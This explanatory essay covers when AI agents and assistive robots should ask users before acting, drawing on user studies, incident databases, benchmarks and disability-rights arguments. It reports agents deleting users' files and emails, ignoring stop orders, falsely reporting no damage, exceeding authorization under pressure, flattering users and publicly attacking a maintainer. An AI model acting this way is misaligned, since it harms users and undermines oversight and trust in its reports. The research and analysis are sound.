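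Those 18 actions come from Yan's main experiment, which tested whether people can reduce the number of questions by writing rules beforehand. In August 2026, 121 US residents from outside the software industry completed an online simulation, and Yan excluded eight of them, leaving 113. Participants supervised an AI agent through one scripted day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. Eleven of the agent's actions were necessary for the day's stated goals. The other seven went beyond those goals and included reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

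One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that the model referred to them. A third set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

| | Approved every action | Model chose what to refer | Wrote rules in advance |
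|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts about unrequested actions that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer than the people who had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than the remaining group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions.

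Participants put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent therefore asked them about 199 of the 245 unrequested actions, and they approved 133. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". A ban would have had no downside that day, because the agent didn't need any private information, but participants couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule.

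Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. One of the seven unrequested actions was calling the airport to confirm the flight, and 88% of the people who saw every action allowed it, presumably because it seemed helpful. But the results matched people's earlier stated preferences no better than the second group's did, which suggests that the rules didn't simply let people get more of what they wanted.

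Yan can't say why the rule-writers approved so much. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control. Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, since Yan later recruited extra people for the third group only. Nobody had real money or messages at stake, so people might be more careful with their own bank accounts.

The results still show a weakness in the rule for asking, because the p × L calculation holds only if the person answers correctly. If they click "approve" out of habit, the question interrupts them and removes little of the risk.

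### When every answer takes effort

Yan's first group spent about eight seconds on each prompt. A prompt can take much longer for someone who answers with her eyes. Eye-controlled software usually selects a button when the user has rested her gaze on it for a set time. Shortening that time speeds up her answers but makes her more likely to select things she only meant to look at. She also has to look away from what she was doing to answer, so she can't keep watching a fork coming towards her mouth.

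Suppose she needs 20 seconds to notice a prompt, read it and answer. Eighteen prompts would take six minutes, and an assistant that asked 100 questions a day would take up more than half an hour. If tiredness made her gaze less steady, her later answers would also be less reliable. In terms of the rule, c rises, and so does the chance that her answer arrives wrong, which can be called q. As long as q is smaller than p, the arm should ask when:

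(p − q) × L > c

Suppose a system has a 0.37 chance of error if it acts without asking, and an error does 10 units of harm. If asking lowers that chance to 0.1, it prevents 2.7 units of harm on average, which still justifies a question that burdens the user by 1 unit. If asking lowers the chance only to 0.3, it prevents 0.7 units on average, which doesn't justify the question.

Under this rule, a person who finds it hard to answer questions would live with more of the arm's guesses than someone who can click a button. If the burden of a question is 5 for this woman instead of 1, the arm stops asking her about the cup and the pills, because 3.7 is less than 5. A wrong guess may also harm her more, since she can't get up and fetch the pills herself. If that raises L to 20, the arm should ask her after all. A designer who measured c and L on able-bodied volunteers would get both values wrong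 for her.

Designers can make questions less of a burden. The planner by Javdani and colleagues would already move the arm straight ahead between the two objects, so the arm could ask during that movement without making the user wait. It could also infer more from each signal. *Intention Reasoning for User Action Sequences* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheelchair-mounted arm whose user points a laser at objects. If the user points at a canister and then at an open container, the system assigns a probability of 0.93 to pouring. Combining what people usually do with an object and what its parts allow reduced interactions by an average of 14% compared with inferring only the task, and by 53% compared with inferring only the action.

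Yan suggests a countdown for reversible actions, after which the agent proceeds unless the user has cancelled. This suits someone who can react quickly, but a five-second countdown doesn't protect a user who needs 20 seconds to answer, and the software would record her silence as consent.

### Reading the error from the brain

Some researchers hope systems can do without an explicit answer from the user. When a person sees a device do something she didn't intend, her brain activity changes briefly, typically within about half a second. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up this change, called an error-related potential. A system that detected it could stop or change course without making her press, say or look at anything.

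Detection is imperfect, so the system should treat the detector's signal as evidence when calculating whether to ask. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector picks up 85% of wrong movements and also raises a false alarm on 15% of correct ones. The arm starts towards the cup with its usual 0.37 chance of being wrong. If the detector gives no signal, that chance falls to 0.0555/(0.0555 + 0.5355), or about 0.09. If a wrong movement counts as a loss of 10 and a question as a loss of 1, the arm can carry on without asking. If the detector signals an error, the pills become the likelier goal at 0.77, and the arm can turn towards them with a 0.23 chance of being wrong. Asking is still justified if a question counts as a loss of 1, but not if it counts as a loss of 3.

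The benefit shrinks when the arm is usually right. If only five movements in 100 are wrong, the same detector raises an alarm for about four of them and for 14 of the 95 correct ones, so more than three quarters of its alarms are false. Stopping the arm at each alarm would infuriate the user. It would be better to use the detector only when the system's confidence was already low.

The signal also comes too late for some errors. A slow arm has time to turn back, and a speech BCI that shows a draft could flag a sentence before speaking it, but a prosthetic leg on the stairs may not have half a second to wait. The brain also reacts only to errors the user notices, so the method can't help a blind man who doesn't know that his phone has named the wrong medicine.

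An error signal also differs from an answer in that the user doesn't choose to send it. She may flinch at the arm's sudden movement but still want the cup, or she may be surprised by something her visitor said. If the arm treats each reaction as a command, she gives instructions without deciding to, and so loses what Maslen and Rainey call executory control. If the arm only paused when it detected the signal, and let her continue with one deliberate movement, she would still decide whether to go on.

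## Does harm grow as the system acts more on its own?

Every question costs the user some effort, so a designer with a reliable system may let it do more between questions. The system could then make fewer mistakes and still do more harm, because its user would catch fewer of them:

expected uncaught errors = actions × error rate × (1 − chance of catching an error in time)

Suppose an email agent proposes 100 actions and its owner reviews each one before it takes effect. The agent gets 5% of them wrong and she catches 90% of those errors, so on average 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 errors get through. A more accurate agent gets only 2% of 100 actions wrong, but it acts without her approval and she catches only half of its errors in time. On average, 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 error gets through, which is twice as many as before, even though the second agent makes fewer than half as many errors.

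Uncaught errors increase whenever the share of errors that go uncaught grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. Here that share grows fivefold, from 10% to 50%, while the error rate falls by a factor of 2.5. She would have to catch 75% of the better agent's errors to leave no more uncaught than before. People also tend to give bigger jobs to an agent that needs no approval, and a job of 500 actions would leave five errors uncaught.

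The formula counts all errors equally, even though one wrong action might archive a newsletter and another might empty a folder. A designer therefore also needs to know how much damage the uncaught errors do, and whether preventing it justifies the time spent checking. People who approved every action in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds per prompt on average, so 100 approvals would take about 13 minutes, which is worth spending to save a family's photographs but not a newsletter.

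A 90% chance of catching an error may also be too high an estimate. Yan's participants approved 40% of the unrequested actions they saw, although they may have welcomed some of them. Wang and colleagues cite older research in which people who had to check automated recommendations came to accept them without much scrutiny. They also cite work showing that the better a system performs, the less prepared people are to take over from it. As a system makes fewer errors, people can therefore become less likely to catch those that remain.

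### Summer Yue's inbox

A user can also lose control of an agent while she is watching it. Summer Yue asked OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, the agent lost that instruction during compaction, when it compressed its record of the session. She also said that weeks of success with her test inbox had made her overconfident.

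Willison (2026) describes the screenshot Yue posted of what followed. The agent was running commands to delete her emails in bulk. One command contained a comment about a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on the agent's list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and shut down its processes.

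It isn't clear how much she lost permanently. Wang and colleagues describe more than 200 emails as irreversibly deleted. In a message afterwards, which Hindustan Times reproduces, the agent said it had "trashed and archived" hundreds, and people can usually retrieve archived mail. The reported loss had grown by the following week, when, according to Fortune (2026), a speaker at Mobile World Congress said the agent had deleted "her entire inbox".

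Her messages probably failed because the software didn't recognise them as orders to stop. In the release notes for a test version numbered 24 February, a day after her post, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to the list of phrases that halt the agent. The notes don't mention Yue, but she had sent both messages. If the earlier version lacked these phrases, it would have treated her orders as ordinary conversation while the deletions continued.

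The new version still requires the phrase to be the whole message. "Stop don't do anything" isn't among the examples in the notes, so it might still fail. People in a panic don't choose their words to match a list. Someone who speaks through a decoder would have even more trouble with this rule, because one wrong word could make the system treat her order to stop as an ordinary message.

### Forgotten instructions and careless commands

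OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for a journalist who had asked it to find some. It had his whole request but misread it. Yue's agent seems to have lost part of a clear request.

Both systems pursued a goal their user didn't have, but the two failures need different remedies. If Operator had asked, "Do you want me to buy them?", the journalist would have said no. A question at the start would not have helped Yue, because the agent could have repeated her instruction correctly and still lost it an hour later. She needed the software to store her instruction where compaction couldn't remove it, or to block deletions until she approved them.

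The evidence that the agent forgot her instruction is her own diagnosis, and she wasn't certain of it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its configuration files, but thought she might have missed one. If she had, the agent could have been following that instruction, which conflicted with hers.

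The agent's explanation doesn't show whether Yue's order to wait was available to it during the deletions. When she asked if it remembered the order, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question repeated the order, so a language model could have given that answer either way. A copy of the text the model was working from at the first deletion would be much better evidence.

Afterwards, the agent added a rule to its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. The rule probably lasts longer in a file than in a conversation, but the agent could still ignore it and delete her emails. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a ban typed into a prompt is one of several requests the agent weighs, and doesn't make the action impossible.

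Several later deletions involved neither a misreading nor a forgotten order. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) describes a developer who asked Anthropic's Claude Code to make 11 repairs. It finished ten, and for the last one it had to rebuild a test copy of his files. The copy contained 614 folders that were really links to his working files. The agent had the right goal but carelessly followed the links, deleting 48,218 working files in 103 seconds along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete.

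CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026) covers a GitHub report by a user of Claude Code. While the software was analysing a machine-learning competition for him, a helper agent set out to clear temporary files, and a faulty command began deleting his personal files and projects. He tried to stop the task, and the software reported that it had stopped, but the deletion continued, lasting about 50 minutes in all. Claude Code then checked that his main folders still existed and concluded that nothing was damaged, although the folders were empty. He lost most of the 116 gigabytes.

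He had far more time to react than the developer, but the false report left him with no reason to. A user's chance of catching an error depends on both how fast the system works and what it tells her.

Backups can make the same kind of mistake nearly harmless. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude deleted William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes when it was only supposed to update page numbers. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox. The developer's older versions were on the same computer as his working files, and the agent damaged both.

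### What changes with autonomy

A few alarming stories can't show whether autonomy makes harm worse in general. Wang and colleagues looked for a pattern in their 695 incidents by sorting them into 12 "failure modes", such as the agent doing more than the user asked, and comparing the 453 low-autonomy cases with the 242 high-autonomy ones. All 12 modes occurred at both levels, but they took different forms. Four of them concern what a user can see, stop or undo:

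| Failure mode | Example at low autonomy | Example at high autonomy | Incidents, low and high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | Alexa sends a couple's conversation to an employee | A folder with 15 years of family photographs disappears while Claude Cowork tidies a desktop | 19 and 19 |
| No timely intervention | An Apple notification names the winner of a darts final that nobody has played yet | A Cursor agent deletes a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds | 6 and 54 |
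| Failed stop or handoff | The chatbot Replika continues its sexual advances after users reject them | Yue's agent ignores her orders to stop | 25 and 17 |
| No effective repair | False claims about a journalist return three days after Microsoft removes them from Copilot | Google's Antigravity erases a whole drive partition while clearing one project's cache | 22 and 20 |

Users see less of what a system does when it acts more on its own, because it works through many steps in the background. With a low-autonomy system, the user typically misses a single action or setting, but with a high-autonomy agent she may not know what it has done so far or what it will do next, and it can build further work on a mistake. An agent made by the company Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went online with the flaw, and one of them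 exposed 18,697 user records.

As agents act more on their own, they also harm more people who never used them. One agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. A second agent wrote code for a volunteer project and, after the maintainer rejected it for being AI-generated, published a post accusing him of discrimination.

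An error can be harder to undo when the system acts instead of answering, because the action may destroy whatever the user would need to reverse it. A wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. Antigravity's command bypassed the recycle bin, so there was nothing in it to restore. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers have to make an action reversible in advance by limiting what the agent may do, because an "undo" button can't bring back what no longer exists.

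Systems with low autonomy can still be dangerous. In one of the low-autonomy cases, a chatbot that did nothing except talk told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there.

### Why the counts don't give a rate

We can't tell from the counts, 453 at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy, which setting is more dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used agents at each level. High autonomy would be almost five times as risky per use as low autonomy if it made up one use in ten, but only about half as risky if it made up half of all uses.

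The databases also leave out most failures that nobody noticed or that companies dealt with privately, and they probably overrepresent severe cases and those covered by English-language news. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 database entries that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in total.

Press reports can also get the cause wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished season of a Swedish programme that disappeared from a production server. Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed "the human factor".

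The incidents date from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so some of the differences may also come from newer products rather than autonomy. Users had no time to intervene in 54 high-autonomy cases and six low-autonomy ones, which fits the idea that autonomy gives users less time to react. However, Wang and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from the size of such gaps.

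They argue that lowering autonomy changes the form a product's failure takes, rather than whether it fails. This is true, but it is a weak reason to doubt that lower autonomy helps, because a failure mode can occur at both levels of autonomy and still be a hundred times rarer at one of them. The categories also came from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases, so it is less surprising that the high-autonomy cases fitted them.

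### The failures that users report

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to find passages in which users described an agent handling a task in a way they hadn't expected. The model found 6,623 such passages in 4,367 posts. In a sample, human judgements agreed with 95% of the failures the model flagged, but the model found only about two thirds of the failures that people identified.

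The most common reported failure, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. In 13.0% of the reported failures the agent ignored instructions, and in 7.5% it did work beyond the scope of the task. In another 10.3% it gave a false account of what it had done, as when an agent reassured the man whose files were still disappearing. In 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking, and in 1.2% it asked when it should have carried on.

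These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't mean that agents ignore 13% of instructions. They also don't show that agents fail to ask a needed question more than three times as often as they ask an unnecessary one, because an unnecessary question is a small annoyance that few people would bother to post about.

Mittal and colleagues examined this problem by surveying 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each participant read descriptions of five of the 23 kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how often participants had experienced it. Agents flattering their users made up 1.3% of the Reddit failures, yet 13 of the 16 people asked about flattery had experienced it.

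The participants also rated how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. The rank correlation was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly opposite. The failures they rated as both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control and taking a consequential step without permission.

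If those judgements are right, the simple formula underestimates the harm. Suppose an agent makes two errors, a mild one that does 1 unit of harm and a severe one that does 10. The user has a 90% chance of catching the mild error and a 50% chance of catching the severe one, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.1 units. A designer who used the averages (a 70% chance of catching each error and 5.5 units of harm per error) would calculate 2 × 0.3 × 5.5 = 3.3 units, which is about a third too low.

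But the survey measured opinions about failures, many of them hypothetical. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. Experience may have given them a more accurate view. Or they may have known about their failures only because those were easy to notice, while others had the same failures without finding out. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. Nearly half of all participants were software engineers, who are better able than most people to check what an agent has done.

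One trend in the Reddit posts fits the concern about autonomy. Failures to follow instructions or agreed plans fell from 31% to 21% of reports over the 18 months, while reports of runaway, wasteful or unfinished work increased. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users responded to agents getting better at following instructions by giving them larger tasks. In the formula, the error rate fell while the number of actions grew.

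### How often agents exceed their authority

Complaints can't provide an error rate, because nobody counts the tasks that went well. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 286 tasks in simulated settings such as offices, shops and clinics. They based 44 on real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and made the rest by varying those. Each task specified what the user had asked for, what counted as finishing it, and one or more actions that went beyond the request. In one task, the agent was allowed to read a programming forum to diagnose an error, but not to post there from the user's account.

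The simulation did not block the forbidden action, but the agent could always finish the task without it. Each task also put some pressure on the agent, such as a vague instruction, a tempting shortcut or a planted message from an attacker. Another type of pressure was so much material that the agent lost track of a limit set early on, which is close to what Yue described.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with Z.ai's GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% against 19.3%). The rate was also about the same among runs that completed the task, 19.1% of which included a forbidden action.

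In pairs of tasks that differed mainly in the type of pressure, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under attack (17.6%). A defence that looks only for hostile messages would therefore miss many of these cases.

A language model graded the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them gave the same grade on 97. The 19.2% is therefore probably about right for these runs, but Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to exceed her authorisation. They built every task around a temptation, and most everyday requests don't contain one. On the other hand, the model checked only for the forbidden actions listed for each task, so it could have missed others. The tasks were also limited to five minutes and 35 steps, and an agent that works all day has more chances to go wrong.

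Every agent in the benchmark could decide whether to consult the user, so the benchmark didn't compare high with low autonomy. The closest comparison is by whether the agent asked the user something before finishing. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked and 21.6% of the runs in which they didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the type of task.

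Asking may have prevented some of the violations, but the agents may also have asked more often when the limits were easier to recognise. The simulated user was another language model, instructed to refuse every forbidden action the agent proposed. Real people get tired and approve things, as they did in Yan's experiment. To measure the effect of asking, researchers would have to randomly assign agents to ask or not, with real people answering.

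### From files to robot arms

Wang and colleagues study incidents mainly from software and leave physical harm to future work, but one of their cases involves a moving machine. A Tesla driver had used the car's Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, it was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite 13 warnings. The car drove under a lorry crossing the road. A woman whose feeding arm has worked for months may likewise be looking at her guests when the arm moves the fork wrongly.

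Forgotten instructions could also affect robots that run on language models. Suppose a user tells her robotic arm at breakfast not to bring her pills until the nurse has called. By evening the nurse hasn't called, but the software has compacted the day's conversation and lost the instruction. When she asks for "the usual", the arm brings the pills with her water. This would be the same mistake that Yue blames for her deleted emails, and the result could be much worse.

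The failed stop is an even closer parallel, because many users would give an arm its tasks and its order to stop through the same microphone or decoder. VoiceGuard sends "stop" straight to the arm's controller, so the command doesn't depend on the language model interpreting it, whereas Yue had nothing like this on her phone.

The speed and scale of the deletions apply less well to robot arms. An agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but a robot arm might move only one cup in that time, in full view of its user. She has a better chance of noticing the error, though she may be less able to do anything about it. If a hot drink spills on her hand, the scald can't be reversed the way deleted files can be restored from a backup.

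Autonomy can also help a robot's user much more than it helps someone with an ordinary keyboard, because the robot may be so hard to control by hand. In one of the wheelchair users' tests of a robot arm, first attempts to grasp a lid succeeded 30% of the time by joystick and 90% with automated help. Suppose 30% of a woman's joystick movements go wrong and she catches 80% of those errors, so that six errors per 100 movements go uncaught. If an autonomous arm makes errors in 2% of its movements and she catches only 20% of them, 1.6 per 100 movements go uncaught. Fewer errors go uncaught, even though she misses four times as large a share of them, because the error rate is one-fifteenth as high.

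Those figures are invented, but they show why the software evidence isn't enough to determine whether harm from robots grows with autonomy. It gives good reason to expect that users will catch fewer errors as autonomy increases, but it gives little information about how far autonomy would reduce the errors of a person with a tremor, and the harm depends on both.

A direct comparison would have to vary only how the user is involved. Wang and colleagues propose doing this with one model on one task, and asking each time whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone a failure. With a robot arm, the same people could use the same machine to fetch pills, pour water and clear a table, first approving every movement, then approving only a plan, and finally hearing only when the job was finished. Researchers would record each error, whether the user caught it in time, how much damage it did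 and how much effort the checking took.

If errors are rare, such a trial has to be large. Researchers would need about 4,700 movements under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.5 and 1 uncaught error per 100 movements, according to a standard calculation that treats the movements as independent. They could learn much sooner how often users catch errors by making the arm err on purpose in harmless ways, such as reaching for the wrong empty cup. If users caught 90% of errors under one arrangement and 50% under another, about 20 deliberate errors in each would probably be enough to detect the difference. Researchers would still need long records of ordinary use to estimate the arm's natural error rate.

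The participants should be people who would depend on the arm, since able-bodied volunteers can push it away or reach for the pills themselves. They should also use it for weeks before the deliberate errors begin, because a participant will watch the arm more closely on her first afternoon than she will later. Yue's agent had likewise worked well for weeks before she gave it access to her real inbox.

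## Do vulnerable users need more protection or more control?

Someone who depends on a robotic arm has more to lose from its mistakes than a volunteer who can push it away. That seems to be a reason to protect her more, but depending on the arm also gives her a stronger reason to want control over it, and many disabled people have already had too much protection. The right balance depends on what makes her vulnerable.

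### Four sources of vulnerability

A system may read a person's signals poorly because of a tremor, slurred speech or a weak neural recording. The person may depend on the system because she has no other help. She may find its errors hard to notice or contest. The same error may also harm her more than it would somebody else. *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults* (London, Razin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this difference in harm with a missed ride to a child's birthday party. A busy relative might be relieved to miss the party, but a grandparent who delights in seeing the children would lose a great deal.

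One person may have some of these vulnerabilities and not others:

| User | Signals read poorly | No other help | Errors hard to notice or contest | Greater damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a tremor who wants her pills | Yes | Yes, once her carer has gone home | Easy to notice, sometimes hard to correct | Yes, if the pills are urgent |
| Blind man identifying a medicine | No | No, if a friend can answer his call | Very hard to notice | Yes |
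| Casey Harrell with his speech BCI | Sometimes | Only much slower methods | Mostly easy, since he sees the text | Yes, in an emergency |
| Summer Yue with her email agent | No | No, she could sort the inbox herself | Easy to notice, hard to stop from her phone | No |

These vulnerabilities multiply each other's effects. Suppose a system gets 2% of one user's requests wrong, she misses 20% of those errors, and each missed error does 5 units of harm. The average harm to her is 0.02 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.02 units per request. If all three figures are twice as high for another user, the average harm to him is 0.04 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.16 units per request, eight times as much. Halving any one of the figures would halve the harm, so a designer who can't lower the error rate can still help by making errors easier to notice.

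But a remedy for one vulnerability may do nothing for another. A confirmation step helps the woman with the tremor, because she knows whether she wants the cup, but not the blind man, who can't check the name he is asked to confirm.

### When the user can't supervise the assistant

London and colleagues' case for protection starts with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that is greater than normal for a person's age but leaves them largely independent. Current assistants mostly wait for instructions. To set a useful reminder, an older woman with this impairment has to use the abilities she is losing to foresee what she will forget, work out the steps, and tell the assistant when to prompt her. London and colleagues therefore consider future assistants that would act without being asked, for example by summarising her conversations and planning her week.

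They imagine a woman in her seventies, Ann, whose doctor suspects diabetes. At earlier visits the doctor urged her to see a dietitian. This time the doctor only mentions sweets and healthier alternatives, and Ann replies, "What do I have to lose?" Both understand that she has agreed to see the dietitian, although neither has mentioned one during this visit. An assistant that summarised only the literal conversation would leave out her agreement.

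Ann's calendar could go wrong in a similar way. She arranges breakfast with her daughter before a ten o'clock appointment, then learns that she has to fast for the 12 hours before the appointment. The two entries don't overlap, so a program that checks only for double bookings would find no conflict.

London and colleagues argue that having Ann check the assistant's work could defeat the assistant's purpose. An assistant that missed her promise has no basis for asking about it. If it asks about everything instead, she may spend more effort supervising it than she saves. It could keep a transcript, but it couldn't identify when she needed to check it, and finding a half-spoken promise there takes the kind of concentration she lacks. If the makers taught her what the assistant tends to miss, she would have to listen for implied promises while taking in a diagnosis.

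The earlier rule for asking questions leads to the same conclusion, because answering takes Ann a lot of effort and the assistant would be asking her to recall things she tends to forget.

London and colleagues suggest that it may be better to leave complex mental tasks to the user until an assistant is highly reliable, with a higher standard for riskier tasks. They also argue that whoever provides such close assistance has a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the user's interests before their own. Doctors have this duty partly because patients can't judge their work. A company with this duty couldn't let Ann's assistant order groceries only from its business partners.

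The argument relies on imagined cases, and language models have improved a great deal since 2023. A current model with notes from Ann's earlier visits might well notice the promise. But the point about supervision still holds, because errors are no easier for Ann to find when they are rarer.

None of this shows that the assistant should overrule Ann. London and colleagues ask what it should do if she wants help with her medical appointments but has forbidden it to reveal that she recently smoked a cigarette. Telling the doctor might protect her health, but the assistant would be informing on her against her instructions.

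### The right to take risks

In a 1972 essay on people with intellectual disabilities, Robert Perske argued that there can be dignity in risk and that safety can be dehumanising. Disability advocates still use the phrase "dignity of risk" for the claim that people should be free to take risks others would avoid. Adults without disabilities eat badly, lend money to unreliable friends and go out on icy pavements without first having to prove their competence. People also learn to judge risks partly by taking some.

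Protection can cause harm that is easy to overlook. How and colleagues report that many care institutions have banned powered wheelchairs entirely because they fear that residents with cognitive impairments will cause accidents. Such a ban prevents collisions, but it also leaves a resident who can't push a manual wheelchair waiting for someone to take her to lunch, and nobody records the wait as an injury.

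The risk may be smaller than the bans suggest. *Powered mobility device use in residential aged care*, an audit of incidents and injuries, counted 55 incidents among 30 residents. None was linked to a death, and 96% needed first aid at most. But these residents had all been allowed to drive, so the figures can't show what would happen if everyone did. By the follow-up, two thirds of the 30 had stopped using their devices or died of other causes.

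Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives the case for control a legal basis. It requires states to recognise disabled people's legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences". They must also be free of conflicts of interest, proportionate, as brief as possible and subject to regular independent review.

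In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted this to mean that states should replace substitute decision-making, in which a guardian decides for someone, with supported decision-making. If nobody can establish what a person wants despite serious efforts, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on their view of her best interests. Some governments disagree. When Canada and Australia ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances.

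Article 12 addresses states, so it doesn't tell manufacturers how to program a wheelchair. It still gives designers a useful standard, because a wheelchair that overrides its driver is making a substitute decision on a small scale. But the committee's fallback, interpreting what a person would want, still requires inferring intent, and a relative or a machine can be confident and wrong about that.

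Dignity of risk also covers only the risks a person chooses. If Ann knows about her diabetes and eats cake anyway, her doctor can advise her but should respect her decision. She hasn't chosen to miss the dietitian's appointment if her assistant loses it. A safeguard that catches the error gives her more control over her life, so protection and control conflict much less over misreadings than over risks she chooses.

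### Wheelchairs for residents who might not be allowed to drive

Two small trials from before the current generation of AI tested whether assistance could let people with cognitive impairments drive safely. In *Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Viswanathan, Little and colleagues, 2011), six care-home residents drove a powered wheelchair through a maze with foam walls. A camera-based program stopped the chair before it hit an obstacle and blocked movement in that direction. A second program estimated whether the driver was lost or needed help, and gave spoken directions. Each resident made eight runs with the system and eight without, and the researchers randomly chose which half of the group started with it.

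| Resident | Collisions per run, without and with help | Metres driven per run, without and with help | View of a fully automatic wheelchair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, aged 97, poor memory and sight | 8.00 and 1.38 | 18.2 and 11.3 | Could not answer |
| 2, aged 71, excellent memory | 1.13 and 0 | 11.3 and 11.3 | Willing, if it worked properly |
| 3, aged 66, poor memory | 0.13 and 0 | 13.9 and 11.3 | Open to it, but preferred control |
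| 4, aged 86, usually excellent memory | 0.25 and 0.13 | 11.7 and 11.3 | Willing, if it worked properly |
| 5, aged 91, poor memory | 0.50 and 0.13 | 18.9 and 11.9 | "I want to be in control!" |
| 6, aged 80, excellent memory | 3.13 and 0.25 | 11.3 and 11.3 | Willing, if it worked properly |

All six residents had fewer collisions when they used the system. Judging by the averages, they had about 105 collisions without it and 15 with it, and two residents accounted for most of the difference. Residents 2 and 6 knew the way but hit things, while residents 3 and 5 rarely hit anything but took longer routes. Residents 1, 3 and 4 all scored 15 out of 30 on a standard test of cognitive impairment, yet their collisions without the system ranged from 0.13 to 8 per run. A rule that set assistance by test score would have given all three the same amount.

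The two residents whose memory problems left them most confused were also the ones who most wanted control. With so few people this may be chance, but their wish wasn't unreasonable, because both drove well. Some residents also caught system mistakes that a fully automatic wheelchair would have acted on. Resident 1, despite her poor sight, said "no sense!" and refused when a prompt seemed to guide her towards an obstacle that the camera couldn't see. Resident 3 ignored wrong directions when he knew where he was going.

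The wheelchair's stops caused frustration. Resident 3 complained that it was "not going where I'm telling it to go", and resident 4 appreciated being told why it had stopped.

How and colleagues tested a similar system in 2013. After blocking the wheelchair for about two seconds, it suggested a way around, such as "try turning left". Five care-home residents enrolled, but three withdrew because of scheduling conflicts, lack of interest or an unrelated health problem. The other two, aged 69 and 62, drove a foam obstacle course once a day, on five days without the system and five with it.

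Both drivers had fewer collisions with the system. It didn't prevent all of them because it had no sensors at the sides or back and couldn't detect objects very close to the camera. One driver completed one of ten right turns without a collision when driving without the system, and all ten with it. Both found driving less demanding with the system, but neither finished the course faster on average. One followed 76.5% of the correct prompts and the other followed 56.4%. Both drove without the system first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

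These results are encouraging but limited. *Intelligent Wheelchairs for Cognitively-Impaired Older Adults* reviews four such studies and reports that two to six users completed each. In both foam courses, hitting a wall was harmless, which may have made drivers careless. Both trials also required consent from each resident's substitute decision-maker, the kind of arrangement the UN committee wants states to replace.

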